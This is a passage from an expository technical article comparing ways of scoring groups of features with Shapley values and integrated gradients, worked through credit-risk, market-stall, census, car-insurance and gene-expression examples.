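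Integrated gradients are easy to compute for a logistic model of a weighted sum, because the slope for each feature is its weight times a factor that all features share. The method therefore divides the change in output in proportion to what each feature adds to the weighted sum. In the original coding, x₂ adds 80 of the 100 points and the group scores 0.80. After recoding, the total and x₂ add 40 each, again 80 of 100. Chen and colleagues prove that the group's summed attribution stays the same under any invertible linear recoding within the group, with or without an added constant. Such a recoding turns a straight path into another straight path through the same cases.

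This does not hold for a ratio. In the bankruptcy example, the features are a company's total assets (x₁), retained earnings (x₂) and sales (x₃). The model is f = σ(−10 + 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 5x₃), and the input is (5, 5, 5). Analysts often replace retained earnings with the ratio r = x₂/x₁, which changes the model to σ(−10 + 3x₁ + 4x₁r + 5x₃) and the input to (5, 1, 5). At the zero baseline the ratio is 0/0, and setting it to 0 reproduces the published scores.

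| Score of the two-column group | Late payments as separate counts | Late payments with a total | Assets and earnings | Assets and ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Summed Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Group Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The summed Shapley value falls because the ratio has no effect while assets are at zero, whereas retained earnings could raise the output on their own. The integrated gradients fall because the term 4x₁r grows with the square of α and so lags behind the others. When the output passes 1/2, at α ≈ 0.22, this term has reached only about 1 of its final 20 points.

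The group Shapley value does not change in either example. It uses only outputs for which the group's features are all at their actual values or all at their baselines, and recoding the columns within the group does not change those outputs. Chen and colleagues recommend forming a group wherever several codings are equally reasonable, as with counts of late payments or of credit inquiries. They see no need to group late payments with income, which has different units.

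The protection covers only changes made within a group. If an analyst divides a column in one group by a column in another, switching on a group no longer means the same thing as before, and the group Shapley values can change too.

### More late payments and a lower score

Regulators and lenders often want credit models to be monotone, meaning that an additional late payment never lowers the predicted risk. Chen and colleagues ask for the same of the explanation: if a late-payment count goes up, the past-due group's score should not go down. They test this with

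f = σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃)

x₁ is the number of late payments, x₂ is the amount overdue, and x₃ is an external credit score. A higher score lowers the risk. All three features are zero at the baseline. One applicant has the values (2, 2, 2), and another, with more late payments, has (4, 2, 2). Each applicant's Shapley values depend on the model's outputs for the eight combinations of baseline and applicant values.

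| Features present | Output at (2, 2, 2) | Output at (4, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | σ(−10) ≈ 0 | σ(−10) ≈ 0 |
| 1 | σ(10) ≈ 1 | σ(30) ≈ 1 |
| 2 | σ(10) ≈ 1 | σ(10) ≈ 1 |
| 3 | σ(−30) ≈ 0 | σ(−30) ≈ 0 |
| 1 and 2 | σ(30) ≈ 1 | σ(50) ≈ 1 |
| 1 and 3 | σ(−10) ≈ 0 | σ(10) ≈ 1 |
| 2 and 3 | σ(−10) ≈ 0 | σ(−10) ≈ 0 |
| All three | σ(10) ≈ 1 | σ(30) ≈ 1 |

Only the row for features 1 and 3 differs noticeably. At (2, 2, 2), a good credit score can cancel either of the past-due features but not both. At (4, 2, 2), it cannot cancel the late payments even when the other past-due feature is absent.

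Feature 3's Shapley value is its average effect over the six orders in which the features can be switched on. At (2, 2, 2), it lowers the output from 1 to 0 when it comes between the other two, in the orders 1-3-2 and 2-3-1, and changes nothing in the other four, so its value is −1/3. The three features' values must add up to about 1, which leaves 4/3 for the past-due group. At (4, 2, 2), feature 3 lowers the output only in the order 2-3-1, so its value is −1/6 and the group's total falls to 7/6.

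Integrated gradients can be computed from each feature's share of the weighted sum. At (2, 2, 2), the features add 20, 20 and −20 points, for a net of 20. The past-due group adds 40 points, so it scores 40/20 = 2.00. At (4, 2, 2), the features add 40, 20 and −20 points, for a net of 40, and the group scores 60/40 = 1.50.

| Score | At (2, 2, 2) | At (4, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients of 1, 2 and 3 | 1.00, 1.00, −1.00 | 1.00, 0.50, −0.50 |
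| Summed integrated gradients of {1, 2} | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Shapley values of 1, 2 and 3 | 0.67, 0.67, −0.33 | 0.83, 0.33, −0.17 |
| Summed Shapley values of {1, 2} | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Group Shapley value of {1, 2} | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The group Shapley value leaves out the orders in which feature 3, the credit score, comes between the other two features. It averages the group's effect without the credit score (the group-alone effect) and its effect with the credit score (the group-removal effect). Both effects are about 1 for both applicants, and the group Shapley value rises only from 0.99995 to 0.99998.

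The share formula from the previous section gives the same gap. The three-way interaction term is 2 for the first applicant and 1 for the second. The summed score includes 2/3 of this term and the group Shapley value includes 1/2, so the summed score is too high by 2/6 for the first applicant and 1/6 for the second.

Chen and colleagues also work out how the summed Shapley value responds to x₁ in any smooth model with three features. Write s(S) for the slope of the output in x₁ when only the features in S are present. Then the slope of φ₁ + φ₂ in x₁ is

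2/3 s(1, 2, 3) + 1/3 s(1, 2) + 1/6 s(1) − 1/6 s(1, 3)

In a monotone model, all four slopes are zero or positive, so only the last term can lower the total. That term comes from feature 2, whose score subtracts the output when features 1 and 3 are present and feature 2 is absent. Between x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 4, this output rises by almost exactly 1 while the other three barely change, so the total falls by about 1/6.

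For a single feature, Shapley values with a fixed baseline respect monotonicity. The score of feature 1 rises from 0.67 to 0.83, and the group's total falls only because feature 2 loses more than feature 1 gains. Integrated gradients can violate monotonicity even for a single feature. In the model from the first section that returns the smaller of two numbers, feature 1 scores 1 at input (1, 3). If we raise feature 1 from 1 to 4, the output rises from 1 to 3, but feature 1's score falls to 0 because feature 2 is now the smaller number all along the path.

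In a related test, late payments become even later. Suppose x₁ again counts payments less than three months late and x₂ counts those more than three months late, with f = σ(−10 + 5x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃). An applicant at (3, 3, 2) moves to (0, 6, 2) when the three payments counted in x₁ become more than three months late. The record is worse and the model's output is slightly higher, but the past-due group's summed integrated gradients fall from 1.80 to 1.50 and its summed Shapley values fall from 1.25 to 1.00. The group Shapley value stays at about 1.00. As before, the sums fall because the credit score offsets less of the worse record.

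### The public credit dataset

To see whether this happens outside invented formulas, Chen and colleagues used a widely studied dataset from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The task is to predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. They sorted its ten features into six groups:

- Past-due information: the number of times the borrower was 30–59 days, 60–89 days, and 90 or more days late.
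- Balance: the balance on credit cards and credit lines as a share of their limits.
- Income: monthly income, and monthly debt payments and living costs as a share of income.
- Loans: the number of open loans and credit lines, and the number of mortgages and real estate loans.
- Number of dependents.
- Age.

Each of the three multi-column groups could plausibly be coded differently. A lender could record late payments cumulatively, as 30 or more, 60 or more, and 90 or more days late, and debt payments as an amount instead of a ratio.

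The researchers constrained the model, a type of neural network, to be monotone in the late-payment counts and to treat longer delays as more serious. Its AUC was around 85%, meaning that it ranked a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter about 85% of the time. The explanations used a baseline of zero for every feature. Because the researchers coded income in six brackets, with 0 for the highest, this baseline represents a person aged zero who earns at least $50,000 a month.

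They then explained the prediction for a 30-year-old with two payments 90 or more days late, two 60–89 days late and five 30–59 days late, whose balances slightly exceeded the credit limits. Among single features, the balance had the highest score under every method. Among groups, past-due information ranked first under every method, followed by balance and then income, but the size of its lead varied. Owen values, which sum to the group Shapley value within each group, gave past-due information much more weight than summed Shapley values or integrated gradients did.

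Next, they changed one of the five shorter delays into a 60–89 day delay. All three methods raised the score of the 60–89 day column and lowered that of the 30–59 day column, which looks reasonable for each column on its own. But the past-due group's summed Shapley values and summed integrated gradients both fell. Its Owen values did not fall, which the theory guarantees for this model.

The test covers only one applicant, so it shows that the reversal can occur in a model fitted to real data but not how often it does. The applicant is also an unusual choice, because the researchers capped late-payment counts at four when they prepared the data, and a count of five is outside the range the model learned from.

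### Whether a group's score should rise with risk

The past-due score's drop when late payments increase has a sensible interpretation, although Chen and colleagues call it absurd. The summed score at (2, 2, 2) includes the amount needed to offset the effect of a good credit score, and that amount is smaller at (4, 2, 2). The predicted risk is almost 1 for both applicants, so by completeness, the positive contributions must shrink when the credit score's negative contribution does. This may be informative to a reader who wants to know how strongly the features push the prediction in each direction.

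An applicant who receives a list of reasons is unlikely to read the scores this way. An integrated-gradients score of 2.00 cannot be a change in a probability, which can rise by at most 1. A falling score can also change the order of the reasons. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.4 × σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), plus 0.5 if the applicant has an unrelated flaw. Both of our applicants have the flaw. Past-due information has a summed Shapley value of 0.53 for the applicant at (2, 2, 2), which makes it the main reason, ahead of the flaw at 0.50. For the applicant with more late payments, it scores 0.47 and drops to second place.

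With group Shapley values, another late payment can never move past-due information behind a group it previously outranked, provided the model is monotone and the baseline is fixed. If A is the past-due group and B is any other group, the difference between their scores is a weighted average of v(S ∪ A) − v(S ∪ B) over the sets S of other groups. Another late payment can raise v(S ∪ A) but does not affect v(S ∪ B). The demand therefore seems fair on ranking grounds.

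This requirement is weak, however. The group Shapley value met it by rising from 0.99995 to 0.99998 when the number of late payments doubled, an increase too small to notice. It also meets the requirement for every possible group, including those such as late payments and income, for which Chen and colleagues would not insist on it. Monotone scores are therefore not evidence that the analyst has chosen sensible groups.

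A lender could also explain the log-odds of default instead of the probability. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default. These invented models are all logistic, so the log-odds is the quantity inside σ. For the model with the external credit score, it is −10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃, which is additive. The past-due group scores 40 at (2, 2, 2) and 60 at (4, 2, 2), whether we sum integrated gradients, sum Shapley values or compute the group Shapley value. The recoding problems also disappear. The late-payment group scores 80 in both codings, and assets and earnings score 35 with or without the ratio, because both factors of the product 4x₁r are in the group.

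The problematic interactions in these examples all come from σ, which flattens out near 0 and 1. Log-odds are harder for applicants to interpret than probabilities, but a lender that only needs to rank its reasons does not have to show the scores. Switching to log-odds does not help if the log-odds themselves contain interactions between groups, for example if a late payment counts for more when income is low.

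## A category stored as several yes-or-no columns

The lenders who recoded their late payments still had two columns afterwards. But storing a category as yes-or-no columns usually changes the number of columns, and so the number of players in Shapley's formula.

Many models accept only numbers, so an analyst has to turn a category such as occupation into numbers. One-hot encoding creates one column for each possible value, with a 1 in the column for the record's value and a 0 in the others. Dummy encoding omits one of these columns. This loses no information, because a record with zeros in all the remaining columns must have the omitted value.

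Explanation software then gives each column its own score, but the reader wants a single score for occupation. People usually add the columns' scores, and the R function *collapse_shap* does this. In its documentation's example, the columns "age low", "age mid" and "age high" score 0.2, 0 and 1, so age scores 1.2. The subtotal can depend on the encoding, even though completeness still holds.

### The invariance principle

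Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, start from the principle that a variable's credit should not depend on how the variable is coded. They prove that Shapley values satisfy this principle when an analyst recodes each numerical variable separately by a smooth, invertible transformation. The principle applies to one model written with two different codings. A new model trained on recoded data generally makes different predictions, so its scores may justifiably differ.

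Summing the scores of encoded columns violates the principle. Suppose a model predicts how many portions a market stall sells in a day from two variables, the weather (hot or cool) and the product (ice cream, coffee or sandwiches). An ice cream stall sells 81 portions on a hot day and 9 on a cool one. Coffee and sandwich stalls sell 60 in either weather. Half of all days are hot, and the three products are equally common on hot and cool days.

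We want to explain a prediction of 81 portions for an ice cream stall on a hot day, using the conditional value function, as Amoukou and colleagues do. The average prediction is 55 if we know nothing, 67 if we know only that the day is hot, and 45 if we know only that the stall sells ice cream. The Shapley value of heat is therefore the average of 67 − 55 = 12 and 81 − 45 = 36, which is 24. The Shapley value of the product is the average of 45 − 55 = −10 and 81 − 67 = 14, which is 2.

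One-hot encoding replaces the product with three players, one for each column. They are not independent, because a 1 in the ice cream column determines what the stall sells, and so do zeros in both of the other columns. Suppose we switch on heat and the three columns in a random order. In 7/12 of the orders, the product is already known when heat comes on, and heat adds 36 portions. In another 1/6, one product has been ruled out, and heat adds 18 portions on average. In the remaining 1/4, nothing is known about the product, and heat adds 12 on average. The score of heat becomes 7/12 × 36 + 1/6 × 18 + 1/4 × 12 = 27, which leaves a total of −1 for the three product columns.

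| How the product enters the model | Score of heat | Summed score of the product |
|---|---|---|
| One variable | 24 | 2 |
| One-hot encoding | 27 | −1 |
| Dummy encoding, ice cream omitted | 22 | 4 |
| Dummy encoding, coffee omitted | 25 | 1 |

All four rows describe the same predictions for the same stall. Even the choice of omitted column matters, because without an ice cream column, two zeros are needed to show that the stall sells ice cream. The change of sign is less significant than it looks, since the original score was close to zero.

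Under one-hot encoding, the ice cream column's score is −5/6, and the coffee and sandwiches columns' scores are −1/12 each. Amoukou and colleagues show that such scores average many comparisons between subsets of the category's values. For example, the ice cream column's score includes comparisons of ice cream stalls with all stalls and with only those that do not sell coffee. The original variable's score includes no such intermediate comparisons.

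If we treat the three columns as one player, they reveal the product all at once, so v takes the same four values as before (55, 67, 45 and 81). The scores return to 24 and 2 under any of the encodings. Amoukou and colleagues prove this in general for a model with one category and one numerical variable. They also apply it to numerical variables cut into ranges, such as tenths of the data, and stored as yes-or-no columns.

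The principle depends on a given list of variables. An analyst could instead describe the stalls with two questions, whether the product is a drink and whether it is frozen, and might reasonably want a score for each. The case for merging one-hot columns is still stronger than it was for late payments, where each count can vary separately. No one-hot column can change alone, because a 1 can appear in one column only if it disappears from another.

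### Inputs that cannot occur

The conditional version of v uses only stalls that can exist, but the fixed-baseline and marginal versions can use a stall with a 1 in two columns if the columns are separate players.

If the baseline is a coffee stall on a cool day, the output rises from 60 to 81. With the product as one variable, heat scores 36 and the product scores −15. With one-hot columns, some orderings change the ice cream column from 0 to 1 first, which creates a stall that sells both products. Others change the coffee column from 1 to 0 first, which creates a stall that sells nothing.

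Nobody trained the model on such stalls, so its predictions for them are largely accidental. Suppose model A applies the ice cream predictions only if the ice cream column is 1 and the coffee column is 0. Model B applies them if the ice cream column is 1 or the other two columns are both 0. Both models make the same prediction for every real stall. The product's score as a single player is −15 in both, but its summed score is −3 in model A and −27 in model B.

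Dummy encoding avoids the problem when either the input or the baseline has the omitted value. For example, if coffee is the omitted value, the baseline has zeros in both remaining columns. Only the ice cream column differs between baseline and input, so the sum has a single non-zero term, −15. But a method that averages over many baseline records will usually include some with other values.

With integrated gradients, merging the columns leaves their total attribution unchanged, but the method still evaluates the model on impossible inputs. The straight path from a coffee stall to an ice cream stall includes a point where both yes-or-no columns equal 0.5.

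For the marginal version, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the encoded columns' scores a "common misconception" and recommends the Owen value instead. The columns' Owen values add up to the score the category would get if all its columns were treated as one player.

### Tests on simulated and census data

To see how far the sums can stray, Amoukou and colleagues built a predictor with three numerical variables and a category with three equally likely values, a, b and c. The output is a weighted sum of the numerical variables, and the category decides the weights:

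| Category | Weight of X₁ | Weight of X₂ | Weight of X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| b | −5 | −10 | −8 |
| c | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numerical variables follow a normal distribution with mean zero, with a different random pattern of correlations for each category. The average output is therefore zero. One test case is in category a and has the values 0.35, −1.61 and −0.11, which give an output of −5.03. The four variables' scores have to add up to this number under every encoding, but the encodings divide it very differently among the variables. The category's summed score changes sign between one-hot and dummy encoding, and the researchers report that it often differs in sign from the score without encoding. The numerical variables' scores also shift considerably.

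They then repeated the comparison for 1,000 cases. For each case, they divided the absolute error in each variable's score by the size of the correct score and added up the results. They plotted these totals but gave no average. They described the differences as potentially huge for almost all cases, and much worse with dummy encoding than with one-hot encoding.

This measure exaggerates errors in small scores. In the one-hot version of the market stall, both scores are off by 3 portions, which counts as an error of 12.5% for heat and 150% for the product. The predictor is also an extreme case, because a change of category can reverse the effect of every other variable. The test shows that the sums can be badly wrong when a category interacts strongly with other variables, but not that they usually are.

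A test on real data gave milder results. Amoukou and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on marital status, type of employer, race and education, four categorical variables from a well-known set of US census records. The model was 86% accurate. They explained its predictions for 5,000 people, once with sums and once with each variable's columns merged. The order of the variables differed between the two methods for 10% of people. In the overall ranking, which adds up the absolute scores, education was important under the sums and unimportant after merging. The researchers note that the difference could be larger or smaller on other data. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021), they call summing false.

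For most people in this test, sums would have put four variables in the right order. But an analyst can identify these people only by computing the merged scores, which make the sums unnecessary.

### Merging one category or all of them

In a dataset with several categories, columns can be merged in two ways. Amoukou and colleagues' formula for a group of columns is the Merge Shapley value, which merges only that group. Game theorists also call it the generalized Shapley value, from work by Jean-Luc Marichal and colleagues. Merging the columns of every category at once gives the group Shapley value instead.

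The two scores agree if the model has only one encoded category, as in the proof above. If it has more than one, we have to merge them all to restore the original scores. Suppose the stall's data also record heat in two columns, "hot" and "cool". Either column is enough to determine the weather. If we merge the product's columns but not these two, the weather is known before the product in 2/3 of the orders instead of 1/2. The product's score becomes 1/3 × (−10) + 2/3 × 14 = 6 instead of 2.

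The generalized scores also fail to add up if we compute each one in its own game. If we merge only the weather columns and leave the three product columns separate, heat gets 27. Adding the product's 6 gives 33, but the output is only 26 above the average. Merging both categories again gives 24 for heat and 2 for the product.

Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, use this second approach. Their algorithm, Partition-TreeSHAP, adapts TreeSHAP to compute fixed-baseline group Shapley values. TreeSHAP follows the input and the baseline down each tree and records which columns send them in different directions. Partition-TreeSHAP records the original variables instead. It skips any prediction that can be reached only by taking one of a variable's columns from the input and another from the baseline. In the market stall example, it skips any prediction that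 a tree gives only to stalls selling both ice cream and coffee.

Merging also saves computation. An example by Seldon, the company behind the Python library Alibi, uses census records with 12 variables, which dummy encoding expands to 49 columns. Merging the columns back into 12 variables reduces the number of feature sets from about 560 trillion to 4,096. Because methods that need one-hot encoding take so much computation, *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (2020) left them out of its simulations with more than four categorical variables. The paper's own method estimates the conditional version of v with a type of decision tree that handles categories directly.

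### What current software does

According to Amoukou and colleagues, summing was the only way to handle encoded categories with TreeSHAP in 2022. Laberge and Pequignot also noted that SHAP, the Python library that includes TreeSHAP, did not support merging them.

Since then, software has partly removed the need for encoding. XGBoost, a widely used tree-model library, now accepts categorical features by default, according to its *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* release notes. A model that splits directly on the category has one player for it, so there are no column attributions to sum. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) also list support for categorical splits in its C++ code from October 2025. A release candidate for SHAP 0.53 extends the graphics-card version of TreeSHAP to the categories of LightGBM, another tree-model library.

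TreeSHAP still gives one score per column for models trained on encoded columns. SHAP's release notes up to version 0.52 (May 2026) list no option for merging columns in TreeSHAP. In June 2025, the library added a separate tool, CoalitionExplainer, for features that the user has grouped. The R package shapr, from Norsk Regnesentral, also accepts groups chosen by the user, including in its tool for explaining forecasts.

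Alibi has offered both summing and merging for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any kind of model. A GitHub issue, *KernelShap redundant/incorrect API for OHE of the categorical features*, describes summing as incorrect, suggests that it was probably borrowed from TreeSHAP, and proposes removing it. Seldon's census example nevertheless presents the two options as equivalent. Its comparison, on 26 people, shows that merging the columns and using the original variables rank all 12 variables in the same order, but it does not test summing.

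The sums might well have passed, because the example's model is a logistic regression explained in log-odds, which leaves little interaction for the encoding to distort. A tree model that learns a different effect of age for each occupation does have interactions that the encoding can distort.

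## Correlated features in simulations and in a car insurance model

One-hot columns are an extreme case of dependent features. Most datasets have milder cases, such as a person's income and the value of their car. Under the conditional value function, this dependence creates interactions that the model does not have.

### Three copies of one feature

Suppose the model is linear, f = x₁, and the data contain two more columns, x₂ and x₃, that always equal x₁. The average value is 0 and the input is (1, 1, 1). Any one column determines x₁, so under the conditional version, v is 1 for every non-empty set and 0 for the empty set, as in the "at least one" model. Each feature therefore scores 1/3, and the group {1, 2} has a summed score of 2/3 but a group Shapley value of 1/2, even though the model uses only one column and has no interactions. The marginal version gives feature 1 a score of 1 and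 the copies 0, so both scores of {1, 2} are 1.

Fumagalli and colleagues had already found an interaction term in a linear model of two correlated features. A two-feature term cannot make the two group scores differ, but three correlated features also create a three-way term, which can.

Correlations in real data are rarely perfect. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, show that for a linear model the conditional version replaces each absent feature with its expected value given the features that are present. This makes the example easy to compute for weaker correlations. Suppose the three features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ between every pair. At (1, 1, 1), any set that includes feature 1 has value 1, feature 2 or 3 alone has value ρ, and features 2 and 3 together have value 2ρ/(1 + ρ).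 The three-way term is then 2ρ²/(1 + ρ), and the summed score of {1, 2} exceeds the group Shapley value by a sixth of this term.

| Correlation | Summed score of {1, 2} | Group Shapley value of {1, 2} | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.023 |
| 0.7 | 0.746 | 0.650 | 0.096 |
| 0.9 | 0.692 | 0.550 | 0.142 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 |

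The two scores differ little when correlations are weak, because the difference grows roughly with the square of ρ. Both scores also fall well below 1, by more than the difference between them. Although the group contains the only feature the model uses, up to half of its credit goes to a feature outside the group.

None of this happens when the features are independent. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) restates the standard result that, in that case, the interaction terms of the conditional version are the components of the model's functional ANOVA, which splits the model into main effects, pair effects and so on. An interaction term is then non-zero only if the model itself combines the features in it.

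Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, examine a duplicated column in an arbitrary model. Let C be a copy of B, and let A be another feature. Under the conditional version,

score of B + score of C = 2/3 × (v(B) − v(∅)) + 1/3 × (v(AB) − v(A))

If the analyst does not count C as a player, both weights become 1/2. The two results differ by a sixth of the interaction between A and B, so a duplicate does not change the sum if A and B do not interact. The summed score of the two copies is too low if A and B reinforce each other and too high if they are redundant.

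The researchers apply this to fairness audits. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking column that matches it perfectly, two audits of the same function can produce different numbers, depending on whether C counts as a player. One proposed remedy uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, so a copy caused by B gets no credit. The scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

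### The dispute over the value function

An analyst could avoid these interactions by using the marginal version. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend it in almost all cases, arguing that the conditional version confuses association with causation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes a similar criticism. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management because the marginal version creates impossible combinations.

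Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Suppose a dataset contains x₁, x₂ and an engineered column x₃ = x₁x₂. If x₃ is absent, the marginal version almost certainly fills in a value other than x₁x₂. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones that the explanation uses.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application, and illustrates this with credit risk and biological discovery. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of body mass index and weight. Marginal scores show which of the two the model uses, which helps with debugging, while conditional scores spread credit over both and can reveal hidden dependencies. The same reasoning applies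 to groups. If a group's score falls because a column outside the group copies one inside it, an analyst who wants to know which columns the model uses has no reason to accept the drop, but it may make sense to someone who wants to know what information the prediction relies on.

### Two conditions that make the scores equal

Jullum and colleagues use the conditional version and prove that the summed score equals the group Shapley value under two conditions:

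- The model is additive across groups, so f is a sum of functions that each use the features of one group only.
- The groups are independent of one another. Features may depend on each other within a group.

Under these conditions, both scores also equal the group-alone effect. To see why, let S be any set of features outside the group G. Knowing S gives no information about the features in G, and the features in G affect only their own part of the model. Adding G therefore changes the value by the same amount whatever S is:

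v(S ∪ G) − v(S) = v(G) − v(∅)

The group Shapley value is an average of such changes, so it equals the right-hand side. The summed score does too, because each feature's Shapley value is the one it would have in a separate game among only the features in its group, and by completeness these values add up to v(G) − v(∅). If S contains every feature outside G, the left-hand side is the group-removal effect, so all four ways of scoring a group agree.

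The theorem also reduces computation. With 50 features, computing the score of a feature in a group of ten takes a sum of 2⁹ = 512 terms instead of 2⁴⁹. If a single feature is independent of all the others and enters the model as a separate term, its score is that term minus the term's average.

Additivity across groups is enough for the two scores to agree, both with a fixed baseline and under the marginal version. In that version, correlation between groups doesn't affect whether they agree.

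Jullum and colleagues note that data rarely meet both conditions, and that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a product of two independent features in different groups breaks the first condition, but the two scores still agree.

### Ten simulated features

To find out what happens when the conditions fail, Jullum and colleagues drew ten features from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They gave every pair of features the same correlation: 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They sorted the features either into three groups (of four, four and two) or into five pairs. For 100 simulated cases, they computed the mean absolute difference between the summed score and the group Shapley value, averaged over the groups. They rescaled each model's output to a standard deviation of 1 to make the differences comparable.

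Three of the models were linear in the loose sense used in regression, which allows products of features. The first was a weighted sum of the ten features, the second added products of features in the same group, and the third added products of features in different groups. Three nonlinear models followed the same plan. The first was a sum of cosines, one for each feature. The second added terms of the form h(a, b) = ab + ab² + a²b for certain pairs of features in the same group, and the third added them for certain pairs in different groups.

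In the linear models, products of features from different groups did not by themselves increase the difference, but correlation did. The share formula explains the first result, because each product involves only two features. Correlation adds interaction terms that involve three or more features, as in the example with three normal features, and many of these terms divide unevenly among the groups.

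The difference was larger with three groups than with five pairs. The researchers suggest that having more features in a group adds variance to the summed score. Another possible reason is that an interaction's features can be split more unevenly between larger groups. A group of four can contain four of the five features in an interaction, which gives it 4/5 of the term in the summed score but 1/2 in the group Shapley value. For a pair, the difference between these shares is at most that between 2/3 and 1/2, which occurs when the pair contains two of an interaction's three features.

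To separate the two kinds of correlation, the researchers fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups, using the two models whose interactions stay inside groups. When the correlation between groups was low, the two scores stayed close despite the strong dependence within groups, as the theorem predicts. Any increase in the correlation between groups raised the difference with three groups, but only a strong correlation raised it with five pairs.

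The nonlinear models behaved much like the linear ones, except for the one with interactions across groups. Jullum and colleagues report that this model shows a large difference even when the features are independent, and that the difference doesn't increase further as the correlation rises. But the share formula predicts no difference for independent features, because every added term combines only two features, and these lie in different groups under both groupings. For example, if a = 1 and b = 2, h is 8. Its expected value is 1 given only a, 2 given only b, and 0 given neither, so the interaction term is 8 − 1 − 2 = 5. Both scores split this term equally between the two groups.

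The paper does not point out this mismatch. Sampling error is one possible explanation. The researchers estimated each conditional average from 1,000 random draws, and they say this is why the difference is never exactly zero. Terms such as ab² also occasionally produce very large values. However, the nonlinear model with interactions inside groups has terms of the same form and did not show a similar difference, so sampling error may not fully explain the mismatch. Until someone repeats the experiment, the mismatch is not good evidence that two-feature interactions can separate the scores.

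### Car insurance customers

Jullum and colleagues then applied the group Shapley value to a car insurance dataset from Kaggle, with 23 features for 10,302 customers. A random forest of 500 trees predicted whether a customer had made a claim, with an AUC of about 0.82. The researchers sorted the features into three groups:

- Personal information, including age, income, education, job, children and distance to work.
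- Track record, which covers past claims, points for traffic offences, any loss of the licence and time as a customer.
- Car information, which covers the car's value, age and type, and whether it is red.

The average predicted probability of a claim was 0.273, and each customer's three scores add up to the difference between that customer's prediction and this average. The researchers explained four predictions:

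| Customer | What the group scores show |
|---|---|
| Single mother of four, two of whom drive; 27 miles to work; one recent claim | Personal information raises the prediction most |
| Father of two, aged 37; licence revoked in the past seven years; ten points | Track record raises the prediction significantly |
| Married doctor, aged 60; red sports car; three recent claims | Personal information lowers the prediction; track record and, to some extent, the car raise it |
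| Woman aged 50 with a minivan; no claims; 42 miles to work | All three groups lower the prediction |

These explanations are easy enough for a customer to understand. They also take little computation, because three groups require the value function for only 2³ = 8 sets, compared with 2²³, or about 8.4 million, for 23 single features.

The researchers did not compute summed scores for these customers, so the example does not show how misleading sums would have been. The groups are also unlikely to be independent, since income and the value of the car are probably correlated. The conditional version can then credit the car for information about the driver's income, even if the model makes little use of the car itself. The only check on the scores is that they look sensible for each customer.

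### Thousands of genes

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas tried a much larger problem in a workshop paper, *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley* (2021). The data contained measurements of 22,283 genes for each of 127 people, of whom 59 had Crohn's disease, 26 had ulcerative colitis and 42 were healthy. Biologists have collected genes with related functions into 50 "Hallmark" sets, and the researchers used these sets as groups, which left 6,965 genes.

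The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from 100 people to separate patients from healthy controls, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Only 45 genes had non-zero weights. These belonged to 23 gene sets, and the researchers kept all 4,834 genes in those sets because genes in the same set may depend on each other. Under the conditional version, a gene with a weight of zero can still provide information about a gene that the model uses.

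Even 23 groups form about 8.4 million sets, so the researchers sampled 5,000 of them and accepted some error. The model separated patients from controls perfectly among the remaining 27 people. The P53 pathway gene set distinguished the two most clearly, with negative scores for controls and positive scores for patients. Another gene set, for the signalling protein TNF-alpha, showed the largest difference between Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, although the model had never learned to tell the two diseases apart.

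The researchers found earlier studies that support both results but none that support some of the other differences, and they say they are not experts in the field. Looking for supporting studies after seeing the scores is a weak test, and 27 people is a small sample. The example is better evidence that the computation is feasible than that the scores are correct.

### Independent groups and the two ways of averaging

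Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are independent, the marginal and conditional versions of the group Shapley value give the same scores, even if the model is not additive across groups. This is because the group Shapley value uses v only for sets made up of whole groups. When the present groups carry no information about the absent ones, both versions fill in the absent groups in the same way.

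Summed scores do not have this property. In an example from the same paper, the model is f = x₂x₃, all features have mean zero, and the groups are {1, 2} and {3}. Feature 3 is independent of the other two, which may depend on each other. Under the marginal version, the summed score of {1, 2} is half of the output. Under the conditional version, it is

½ x₂x₃ − ⅙ E[X₂ | X₁ = x₁] x₃

If feature 1 is a copy of feature 2, the summed score at (1, 1, 1) is 1/3 under the conditional version and 1/2 under the marginal one. The conditional version produces the same game as the earlier example of a firm and two workers, because either copy is enough to complete the output with feature 3. Dependence inside a group can therefore distort a sum even when the groups are independent, if the model combines features across groups.

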